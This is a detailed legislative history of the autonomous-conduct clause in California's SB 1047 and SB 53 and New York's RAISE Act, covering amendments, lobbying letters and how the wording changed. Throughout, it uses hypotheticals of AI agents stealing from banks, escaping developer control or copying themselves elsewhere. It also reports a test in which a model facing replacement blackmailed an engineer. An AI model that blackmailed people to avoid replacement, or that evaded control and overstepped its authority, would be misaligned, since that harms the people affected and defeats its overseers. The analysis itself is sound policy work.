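Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had more visible influence on the August amendments than any other developer. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. In the letter, the company said it took two catastrophic risks very seriously: large-scale misuse and "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways."

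In its letter, Anthropic requested only two changes to the definition of critical harm. It asked lawmakers to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives and to remove the "vague catch-all" for other grave harms. It did not discuss the autonomy condition or the crime condition. The final definition has no military exclusion and still includes the catch-all.

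So the new wording did not come from Anthropic's letter. If the wording first appeared on July 3, it was already in the bill when Anthropic wrote. If it appeared in August, it was not among the detailed requests in the letter. Anthropic might have raised the matter privately, but nothing in the letter suggests that it did.

On other points, the August amendments closely matched Anthropic's requests. They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, removed references to perjury and dropped the rules on uniform pricing, as Anthropic had asked. They also said courts should consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, another of Anthropic's requests. Anthropic had asked for a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and the amendments set it at $10 million.

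Anthropic's main request was to limit enforcement before any harm had happened. The resulting amendment limited civil penalties, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct before anyone was hurt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* credits Anthropic with the amendment but overstates the change, saying that the attorney general could now sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

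Anthropic (2024) made the same point in a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, and listed other requests that lawmakers had not met. The deadline for reporting incidents was still 72 hours, not the 15 days Anthropic had wanted, and cloud providers still had to check the identity of large customers. The company judged the bill "substantially improved" and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It did not comment on the wording of the clause in either letter.

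The August amendments affected the clause indirectly by weakening the duties attached to it. Until then, a developer's safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead. A developer that never tested whether its agents might steal would still have broken the law, but it would have faced a fine only if the failure caused harm or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

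### What Andreessen Horowitz attacked

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed the bill outright. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden startups, expose their founders to perjury charges, put open-source models at a disadvantage and require a "kill switch" that hackers could exploit. It also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce and applied to developers with no connection to California.

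In its list of vague terms, the firm picked out "reasonable assurance" and three words in the definition of artificial intelligence, "outputs", "influence" and "environments". "Limited human oversight" is not on the list, though it would have been an easy target if it was already in the bill. When the firm quoted the definition, it replaced the phrase about systems varying in their level of autonomy with an ellipsis, so autonomy was evidently not what worried it. The letter also quotes the bill as referring to "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without the word "materially", which supports the August date for that word.

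The letter's argument most relevant to the clause is that existing law already punishes the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The firm cited examples such as federal crimes involving weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which correspond to the first two harms in the bill's definition. It gave no example for autonomous crime, and one would have been hard to find, because criminal law punishes people. If an AI agent empties a bank's accounts without being told to, there may be no one who committed theft. The firm's preferred approach, penalising "bad conduct" rather than the technology, works only when a person is responsible for the conduct.

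Someone could still sue the developer for negligence. But the firm said that contracts between developers and users often prevent claims for purely financial losses, which suggests that such a suit might fail. The firm was objecting that SB 1047 would expand liability, but this limit on claims would give the bank in the example a reason to want the expansion.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) summarised his concern as which models the bill covered. His complaint about selecting models by size and cost concerned the definition of a covered model and did not address the list of harms or the words "limited human oversight".

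The clause did take some account of how people used a model, because it depended on how closely they supervised it. But it applied only to models that had already met the thresholds for computing power and cost, so rewording it could not have brought in the smaller models that worried Newsom. The veto therefore gave Wiener no reason to reword it. Afterwards, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener began work on a narrower bill.

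## SB 53 from January to July 2025: the clause returns in a narrower bill

When Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, it contained no definition of harm. The bill was a single sentence declaring an intent to pass a law that would set safeguards for frontier models and help the state use AI. The sentence also said the law might draw on the findings of the experts Newsom had convened after his veto, who had not yet reported.

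The autonomous-conduct clause returned in SB 53 on February 27. By July it had a new crime condition, but its autonomy condition had the same wording as in February.

### The working group's report

The experts, known as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, had three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on June 17. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length when they analysed SB 53 for a hearing on July 16.

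Most of the recommendations concerned information. The group wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and how they addressed them, and to report serious incidents. It favoured independent outside assessments, and suggested protecting whistleblowers who reveal dangerous conduct even if that conduct is legal. It also advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

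The group listed loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a risk for which the evidence was "unclear but growing". It also warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight mechanisms. It concluded that oversight should extend to models still in internal testing.

These passages support including autonomous conduct in a definition of harm, but they don't indicate how little human control there must be or which crimes should count. The clause's wording can't have come from the final report, which the group published more than three months after the wording appeared in SB 53.

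### A definition for whistleblowers

The February version of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), had two parts. One set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The other barred developers from punishing employees who warned of a "critical risk". The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of four ways. The autonomous-conduct clause described the third way.

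The crime condition came almost unchanged from SB 1047, the vetoed bill. It covered any Penal Code violation that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", and soliciting or aiding such a violation. The definition of employees also suggests that the drafters worked directly from the old text. It mentioned advisers who assess "critical harm from covered models", using two SB 1047 terms that this version of SB 53 did not define.

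The autonomy condition changed more. SB 1047 referred to "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and SB 53 kept only "limited human intervention". The shorter phrase was probably somewhat broader. An engineer who watches an agent all day without stepping in is supervising it but not intervening, so SB 53 would cover the agent's actions, whereas SB 1047 had left their coverage in doubt. The new wording would also cover an agent that disguises a theft from three engineers who are watching it. It more clearly covers a theft that a criminal tells an agent to commit, because intervening suggests stepping into something already under way, and the order came beforehand. A clerk who approves 40,000 transfers unread remains a difficult case, since each approval is arguably an intervention.

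SB 53 also changed the list of harms, adding a model "evading the control of its developer or user" and leaving out SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to remove the catch-all in 2024, but no document connects that request to the omission.

In this version, the definition determined which warnings the bill would protect. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law. The bill's sponsors argued that this was not enough because dangerous behaviour at an AI company might not be illegal. A broad crime condition helps employees who want to report a danger. An engineer who thinks an agent could steal a billion dollars needs only "reasonable cause" for the belief, and does not have to work out whether theft appears on a list of serious felonies.

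The clause attracted little attention that spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered the March 27 version of the bill, which used the same words, and received no opposition in time for its April hearing. The committee's staff mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control in their opening summary of the dangers, but not crimes by models. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's log of its progress, *CA SB53* (2025).

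### The July 8 text

Three weeks after the working group's report, Wiener amended the bill to add disclosure requirements for large developers. The new text replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk" and split the definition into two parts. The first kept the threshold of harm at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The second required the harm to involve at least one of four listed "dangerous capabilities".

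| Part of the definition | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, February and March 2025 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy condition | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "limited human intervention" | "limited human intervention" |
| Crime condition | Penal Code crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Extortion, theft, or a "serious or violent felony" |
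| Cyberattacks | Separate, on critical infrastructure only | Separate, of any kind | Separate, including assisting in one |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Amount of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 100 people or $1 billion |

The phrase "serious or violent felony" appeared in SB 1047 for a few weeks in the summer of 2024. On its own, it probably did not cover a bank theft committed without force or threats. The July text avoided that problem by also naming extortion and theft, "including theft by deception".

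It was still narrower than the February wording, because California's list of serious felonies does not name involuntary manslaughter, the usual charge for a death caused by gross negligence. If driverless cars misread a new road sign and killed 150 people, a court would have had to rely on the list's general entry for felonies in which the offender personally inflicts great bodily injury to apply the clause.

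Dropping the words about soliciting and aiding crimes mattered less. In California, a person who helps or encourages a crime is guilty of the crime itself. If an AI agent hired someone to burn down a refinery, its conduct could therefore still count as arson once the refinery burned.

Splitting the definition also loosened the autonomy condition. In February, the harm had to come about "through" a model's conduct with limited human intervention. In July, the model needed only the capacity for such conduct, and the harm had to arise from an incident "involving" that capacity. Suppose a thief directs a model step by step through a $1.2 billion theft that it could have carried out alone. The February clause would not apply, because the thief intervened throughout. Under the July text, a prosecutor could argue that the theft involved the model's capacity to steal unaided.

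Before release, a developer can test what a model is able to do but not what it will do, so a list of capabilities suits testing at that stage. The new term referred to what the model itself could do, unlike "hazardous capability" in SB 1047's early drafts.

The autonomous-conduct clause still did not include cyberattacks. The bill covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" regardless of how closely a human directed the model.

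Evading control was also a separate item, and it did not require a crime. It could cover a model that copied itself to outside servers and then caused a disaster without doing anything criminal. It would not clearly cover the bank's agent, which used credentials the bank had given it and may never have escaped anyone's control.

The incident-reporting rules covered more than any of these definitions. Developers had to tell the attorney general about any "loss of control" of a model that caused death, injury or financial damage. The rules set no minimum amount and did not require a crime. Developers also had to report a model that deceived them to subvert monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it.

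### The committee's amendments

The privacy committee approved the bill on July 16 with further amendments that Wiener had accepted. The amendments lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50. They also added murder and assault to the named crimes and replaced "theft by deception" with "theft by false pretense", which is closer to the usual California term.

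The drafters probably also removed "serious or violent felony". Murder is already a serious felony, so naming it makes most sense if they were removing the general phrase, which was gone by September. Without that phrase, the clause would have excluded some destruction of property. If a model burned down an empty refinery and caused $2 billion of damage, for example, that would be arson, but not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

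The privacy committee's staff explained most of the larger amendments, such as the new requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. They gave no reason for changing the crimes or the number of casualties, though those changes may be among what they called "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The autonomy condition was still "limited human intervention" after the hearing.

### From a ban to a duty to disclose

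SB 53 did not include SB 1047's ban on release, under which a dispute over the word "limited" could have decided whether a company could sell a product. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) presented the July version as a new attempt at regulation after the veto of a bill that would have held companies liable for harm. Wiener made the same contrast when he announced the amendments on social media, ending one post with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

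The July text required a large developer to publish a protocol describing how it tested for catastrophic risks and what it did to reduce them. When it released a model, it also had to publish the results of its assessments. A developer that released a model after concluding that it posed a catastrophic risk had to explain its reasoning. The committee's amendments then required an explanation for every new model.

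This made a broad definition less burdensome for developers. If the clause covered agents under light supervision, a developer would have to describe how it tested them, but could keep selling them. A developer that read the clause narrowly might leave those agents out of its protocol. The attorney general could then sue, but the dispute would be over what the protocol left out.

The committee's amendments also left much of the interpretation of the clause to developers. Each would have to publish the threshold at which it considered a model to have a dangerous capability, and report to the attorney general when a model first crossed it. For the autonomous-conduct clause, each developer would have to decide what test result would show that a model could steal or kill with limited human intervention. A company could set its threshold high and have less to report, although outsiders could see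 and criticise its choice.

The definition still affected penalties. Under the amendments, a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophic risk could cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that. Otherwise the maximum was $100,000. A material risk of death or serious injury was enough for the higher penalties, so the definition mattered mainly for financial harm. If a developer knowingly ignored its own protocol and so risked an agent draining a bank's funds, it might face the higher fine only because of the autonomous-conduct clause.

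### What sponsors and committee staff argued

In an April letter, the bill's sponsors and their allies argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to know of a danger but that company contracts might stop them from reporting it. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill implemented the working group's recommendations, while acknowledging that the group had not endorsed any legislation. They described the new duties as minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. Neither letter, as the committees quoted it, discussed the autonomy or crime condition.

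The privacy committee's staff came closer to explaining the clause than the analyses of SB 1047 had. They argued that all four dangerous capabilities met the working group's test of marginal risk, because each would have required expert knowledge before frontier models. That is true of building a weapon or writing malware, but a bank employee with the right password can steal without expert knowledge. The staff also gave a reason that fits the clause better, which was that models able to work "with minimal or no human prompting" could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not.

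That phrase describes more independence than the bill required, since the bill's "limited" intervention can be more than minimal. Staff did not comment on the difference. They also compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which had passed the previous month, and found their definitions of risk similar. They did not mention that New York worded its autonomy condition differently.

Staff cited tests to support their concern about loss of control. In one, Anthropic's researchers told a model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model blackmailed the engineer. Blackmail is a form of extortion, one of the crimes the July text had just named. The example may have influenced the drafters, but staff did not say so.

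### What industry objected to

Chamber of Progress opposed the bill and called its definition of catastrophic risk vague. It singled out the evasion of human control as a "highly abstract" risk for which the bill gave no technical criteria. However, its letter is weak evidence about the July wording, because it attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the bill had used in February but had since replaced with one based on computing operations.

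The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. In a letter that the privacy committee quoted at length, they objected to the autonomy condition, complaining that the dangerous capabilities included things existing software could already do, such as assisting in a cyberattack or committing a crime with "limited human intervention". They noted that ransomware could already disrupt critical infrastructure and cause deaths and large losses.

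They wanted the bill to focus on risks unique to advanced AI and to adopt the working group's test of marginal risk. They also suggested excluding several categories of risk, including blackmail, "theft by deception" and cyber threats, which would have removed much of the crime condition. The committee's amendments renamed "theft by deception" but kept the crime, and also kept extortion.

The coalition also objected that the harm could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, which it said greatly expanded the bill. The difference could matter to the bank, because an agent might steal $1.2 billion in thousands of small transfers over several months, which the July text would have counted together.

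The letter shows that industry groups disliked the phrase "limited human intervention", but they did not propose another. Requiring less human involvement would not have resolved their complaint, because ransomware, once released, can spread and lock computers with no human involvement and so would meet even a very strict autonomy condition.

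## The RAISE Act from March to June 2025: "no meaningful human intervention"

In the spring of 2025, New York's RAISE Act had the same autonomy condition as California's SB 53, "limited human intervention". On June 9, three days before the legislature passed the act, an amended version replaced "limited" with "no meaningful".

The text as passed, which AGORA reproduces, defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the conduct of a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. The model's conduct also had to be something that, if done by a human, would be a Penal Law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime.

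### What New York took from SB 1047

The crime condition came almost word for word from the final text of SB 1047. One sign of this is the phrase "gross negligence", which is not one of the mental states that New York's Penal Law defines (intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence). A court would probably treat gross negligence as criminal negligence, which also involves a gross departure from reasonable care. But the clause left out knowledge, so it might not cover a crime that requires only knowledge, such as using a computer without permission.

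| Part of the definition | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, March 5 and May 16 | RAISE Act, June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy condition | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Crime condition | Penal Code crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same, under New York's Penal Law | The same, under New York's Penal Law |
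| Amount of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | 100 people or $1 billion | 100 people or $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | Separate, on critical infrastructure only | Not listed | Not listed |
| Other grave harms | Catch-all | Not listed | Not listed |
| What the developer did | Creation, storage, use or release | Creation, use, storage or release | Use, storage or release |
| Harm inflicted by another person | No separate rule | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts if the developer's part was substantial and the person's conduct foreseeable and preventable |

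New York never listed cyberattacks, but the autonomous-conduct clause covered some of them. Deliberately destroying computer data is a crime under the Penal Law, so the clause could apply to a model that wiped a power company's systems on its own. It would not apply if a hacker directed the model step by step, although SB 1047 would have covered that attack.

Assembly Member Alex Bores discussed the bill on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*The RAISE Act*) about a month before it passed. He said it did not require developers to consider cyber risk because "it's really already there and maybe that ship has sailed."

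Without the catch-all, the bill covered only the harms it listed. If a terrorist used a model to plan bombings with ordinary explosives that killed 300 people, SB 1047's catch-all might have applied, but neither of New York's categories would, because the terrorist was in control and the bombs were not among the listed weapons.

New York also left out SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information. Bores thought the phrase "materially enabled" had the same effect. He said a developer would not be responsible if a model gave the same general account of building a nuclear weapon as a Google search.

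### When "limited" became "no meaningful"

The March 5 print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required that a model act "with limited human intervention". The New York State Senate version of the second print, known as the A print, used the same words. The Assembly's B print introduced the phrase "no meaningful human intervention". Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates the Assembly's A print to May 16 and its B print to June 9.

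Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary written after the act passed, still gives the earlier condition, "limited human intervention". It also describes yearly independent audits, which the B print had removed, and fines of $10 million and $30 million, which the March print did not contain. Only the A print has both, so the firm almost certainly summarised that outdated text. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a July summary by another law firm, quotes the passed wording correctly.

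New York used "no meaningful" before California did. SB 53 still had "limited human intervention" when a California committee heard the bill on July 16, more than a month after New York's change.

It is harder to tell which state influenced the other earlier in the year. SB 53 adopted "limited human intervention" on February 27, and the first RAISE print used it six days later. But Bores had been circulating drafts for months. In January, MIT Technology Review described one in a report that Government Technology republished as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. That draft already had the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion that SB 53 adopted in February. The report gave the autonomy condition as "limited human oversight", which may be a paraphrase of the draft.

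Bores said on the podcast that legislators working on frontier AI bills in about six states had a group text. It is therefore plausible that New York and California legislators worked together on drafting, but he did not say who was in the group or whether they exchanged wording.

### What the change did

The new condition is narrower. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal from a bank, leaves it alone for a week, and returns once to redirect it from a well-defended payment system to a weaker one. The March wording would cover the theft because the criminal's intervention was limited. The June wording probably would not cover it, because the intervention was also meaningful, since the theft might have failed without it.

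It is less clear whether the June wording covers a criminal who gives the order and never returns. Bores's explanation of the older wording suggests that it did. He said the condition protected developers when a determined person could "really abuse and twist and modify a model" to make it break some obscure law. But he said the clause would apply if he could just tell a model to do something and it largely did it. Under the June wording, a developer could argue that choosing the crime was the most meaningful thing any human did, and so counts as intervention. The reply, as with SB 53, would be that an order given beforehand is not an intervention.

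The change makes less difference in the case of the clerk who approves 40,000 transfers without reading them. His approvals are technically interventions, but hardly meaningful ones, so the clause would probably still apply. If he checked each transfer and the agent's false invoices fooled him, the developer would have a better argument that the clerk had intervened meaningfully.

"Meaningful" is still vague, and the act did not define it. But a court applying the word would ask whether a person's involvement could have affected the outcome, while "limited" could refer simply to the amount of involvement.

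The sponsors have not publicly explained the change or attributed it to anyone. The change fits the purpose Bores had given for the condition, since it further protects developers from responsibility for what determined users do. The same print also made large concessions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the last amendments removed two of the bill's four main requirements, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. On the podcast, Bores had called audits "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core".

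The timing of the new wording suggests that it may have been another concession to industry, but the drafters may instead have thought "limited" too vague.

Without the whistleblower section, the definition also had fewer uses. In the earlier prints, critical harm determined which employee warnings the act protected, as in the first versions of SB 53. Bores told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. That law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, which would include a release that the RAISE Act prohibited.

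### When another person does the damage

The definition ended with a rule on harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor". In the March and May prints, such harm counted against a developer only if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. The June print instead required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

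These tests resemble the ones courts use in negligence and product liability cases. They mattered most for weapons, because a person usually builds or uses the weapon, but they could also limit the autonomous-conduct clause. If an agent hired someone online to burn down a refinery, its conduct would amount to soliciting arson. But an intervening human, the arsonist, would have inflicted the harm, and the developer could argue that arson was not a probable consequence of releasing the model.

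The third test benefits developers that take precautions. Suppose a thief steals a model from a developer's servers and lets it attack the banking system on its own. The developer would have had difficulty denying under the March wording that its model made the crime easier, but under the June wording it could answer that it had taken every reasonable security measure.

A coalition letter on the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* page objected that developers would have to answer for third parties' misuse of AI tools, including applications that others had built on a developer's model. The letter cites the audit requirement, so it was about one of the earlier prints. The new tests partly addressed this objection, but nothing shows that the letter prompted them.

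The June print also removed "creation" from the list of developer activities that could lead to a critical harm. The removal might matter if a model caused a disaster during training, before anyone had used or released it. The attorney general could still try to rely on "storage", since a developer has to store a model while training it.

### The ban and the duty to report

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped the RAISE Act with SB 53 and a Michigan bill as part of a shift from liability towards transparency after SB 1047. Most of the act fit that description, but like SB 1047, it also banned deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it separately required safeguards against such a risk. The attorney general could sue over a violation of either provision before any harm had occurred. A later rewrite of the act removed the ban.

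"Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing. Bores said he wanted to cover internal use because more of the risk was now coming from it. A developer that used its newest agent to manage its own payments might therefore have broken the law even if it never sold the agent.

Because of the ban, the June change in wording could have affected which products reached the market. A developer could design an agent to wait for human approval before making any large payment, then argue that the agent could not steal $1 billion without meaningful human intervention. The approval step would be a real safeguard if people read what they approved, but the developer's argument would be much weaker if testing showed that they usually did not.

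The March print capped fines at 5% of a developer's total spending on computing power to train frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations. A company that had spent $2 billion could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first violation. The A print replaced these percentages with caps of $10 million and $30 million, which the passed text kept.

The A print also required developers to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 listed evading control as a separate type of dangerous conduct. Under the New York bill, harm caused by an escaped model counted as critical harm only if it came through a listed weapon or conduct that met the crime condition.

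Developers also had to report each "safety incident" within 72 hours. As in SB 1047, one kind was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The others were the theft or escape of a model, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. Each counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suspected that models were already doing what the first kind described. He mentioned a friend whose coding agent had made unintended changes to a database. Bores replied that such an event would not be reportable unless it increased the risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A bank's agent that secretly moved $5,000 to its own account might qualify, because it could be evidence that the agent would later steal far more.

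The June print added "a known incidence of critical harm" to the definition. This filled a gap, because a completed disaster did not automatically fit any of the four kinds. If an ordinary customer asked an agent to steal $1.2 billion and it did, the agent would not have acted "other than at the request of a user", and the developer might have argued that the customer's use was authorised. Under the June text, the theft was reportable if it met the definition of critical harm, including the new autonomy condition.

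### Who helped to shape the bill

Bores worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, including at the data company Palantir, and has a master's degree in computer science. He said he began with the public arguments over SB 1047 and accepted about 95% of the criticisms. He began circulating a draft around July or August 2024. He sent it to five or six major AI labs, asked them to mark what they could not accept, and sent a revised version in December. He estimated that he adopted around 90% of their feedback.

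Bores did not name the labs or list their requests, so his account does not show whether a lab proposed "limited human intervention" as an alternative to SB 1047's longer phrase. In an October interview for Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said that some groups had engaged substantively with the drafts, while others, including California venture capital groups, had declined to propose changes and later spent money to defeat the bill.

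The sponsors' short name for the clause, "automated crime", came from the podcast. Labenz used the phrase for the category, and Bores replied that he had never used it but thought he would from then on. When the Senate passed the act on June 12, Gounardes (2025) announced in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that it required safety plans to guard against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction".

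That description was broader than the definition. The announcement also mentioned AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, neither of which was a separate category of critical harm. It did not explain the change to "no meaningful human intervention".

### What supporters and opponents wanted

The act's supporters included labour groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, and Transformer cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. They supported the bill as a whole, so their support shows little about how they wanted the clause to be worded.

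Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the definition when the bill was still a draft. She thought that limiting critical harms to catastrophes overlooked problems such as workplace surveillance and injuries among workers whose pace is set by an algorithm. Bores was sponsoring separate bills on some present-day harms and kept this one to extreme cases.

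Industry opponents mostly objected to the bill's burdens. The R Street coalition said audits and checks before release would slow development and might leave consumers less protected. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers on June 10, warned that the bill would undermine New York's position as a centre for AI. Its letter cannot have prompted the new wording, which had appeared a day earlier.

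The ban was particularly difficult for open-source developers. Labenz pointed out that a company that publishes a model cannot control what others do with it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Bores answered that the bill treated open and closed models alike and left each company to weigh the risks of its own release method. The June text's rule on intervening humans gave open-source developers some protection, but they could still have had to show that no reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

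After the act passed, the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress urged the governor to veto it. Chamber of Progress argued that the act lacked a clear policy rationale, a much broader objection than one to the autonomy condition. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state that year.

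### The dispute over "unreasonable risk"

The act did not define "unreasonable risk", although the ban depended on the term. Labenz asked Bores how a developer could know it had done enough, given that researchers were still learning how to measure what a model could do. A test may fail to reveal an ability because the testers did not give the model the right tools.

Bores called his first answer "totally unsatisfying". He said the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and this bill did the same. Detailed rules, he argued, would soon go out of date because AI was changing fast. He had received about as many requests for more specific rules as for fewer government instructions, which he took as a sign that the balance was about right.

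He was right that the standard is old. Courts use it to judge doctors, drivers and manufacturers. But they can usually compare a defendant's conduct with established practice and a record of past accidents, and no such record existed for billion-dollar crimes by AI models. The standard is also hard to apply to very small probabilities. Labenz noted that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts, on average, to 100 deaths. The act did not indicate whether a risk that small would be unreasonable, and no developer could measure it with confidence.

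The vagueness also gave the attorney general more discretion. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised the authority the act gave state executive agencies. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he said many laws had this issue.

Bores also described the ban more narrowly than the act did. Under the act, the ban applied whenever a release "would create" an unreasonable risk, whatever the developer's tests had found. If a developer tested a payment agent, found no sign that it would steal and released it, the attorney general could still argue that better tests would have revealed the danger. Bores compared the ban to making cigarette companies act once their own research had shown that smoking caused cancer, and said that developers would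 be "largely grading their own tests".

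## SB 53 in September 2025: "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

The autonomous-conduct clause in SB 53 reached its final wording in the first week of September 2025. Since February, the bill had referred to a model acting with "limited human intervention". The enacted version changed this to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". According to LegiScan, the Assembly amended the bill on September 2 and again on September 5. One of those amendments introduced the new wording, probably the second, which made most of the late changes.

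SB 53's final text covers AI conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" if it is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) had a human done it. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

| Part of the definition | July 8 print | Enacted text |
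|---|---|---|
| Autonomy condition | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Crime condition | Extortion, theft, or a "serious or violent felony" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Cyberattacks | Separate, including assisting in one | Only under the autonomy condition |
| Evading control | Listed | Listed |
| Model's part in the harm | The incident involves a dangerous capability | The incident involves a model doing a listed thing |
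| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events counted | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Exclusions | None | Four |

### Human control

The new condition combines two earlier ones. The last version of SB 1047 used "oversight, intervention, or supervision" after "limited", and a bill that New York's legislature passed in June used "no meaningful human intervention".

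Replacing "limited" with "no meaningful" narrowed the clause, as it had in New York. Adding oversight and supervision probably narrowed it further. SB 1047 left it unclear whether all three kinds of control had to be limited or only one. The SB 53 wording is clearer, because "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" means that all three are missing. Any one kind of meaningful control therefore takes a model's conduct outside the clause. If an engineer watches an agent closely but never steps in, the July wording would cover what the agent does, but under the enacted wording the developer can argue that the engineer's oversight was meaningful.

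Human supervision counts even if the human has bad intentions, so the more closely a thief supervises his own AI agent, the less likely the clause is to apply.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires courts to construe its provisions liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours treating token supervision as not meaningful. The wording is also likely to last, because the California Department of Technology has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, it must recommend each year whether to update only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

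Short summaries of the Act simplify the condition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published that September, describes the conduct as "autonomous". That word fits this text better than it fit SB 1047, which covered models under a fair amount of supervision. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary by the forum user tlevin, quotes only "no meaningful human oversight" and omits the words that would let a developer rely on a human's intervention.

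### Crimes and cyberattacks

By September, the bill had dropped the general phrase "serious or violent felony", leaving a closed list of four crimes. The list omits manslaughter and all crimes of property destruction, though a model that wrecked a factory through a cyberattack could still fall under the clause.

A closed list of crimes makes testing easier. A developer can build a simulated bank and see whether its agent steals from it or threatens the staff. The February version would have called for testing for every Penal Code crime that requires gross negligence, which a developer could hardly do.

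The change to the cyberattack provision may have narrowed the definition the most. The September amendments moved cyberattacks into the autonomous-conduct clause and dropped the word "assist". The July text would cover an attack on a power grid in which a hacker directs a model step by step, but the enacted text would not. Under the enacted definition, a model's help to a human is sufficient only when it involves weapons.

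Wiener still described the bill more broadly. At a September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assembly Member Diane Dixon asked about the worst scenario the bill addressed. Wiener's examples included models that make it easier to disable banks or the power grid. The enacted text no longer covers models that only assist in an attack by making it easier.

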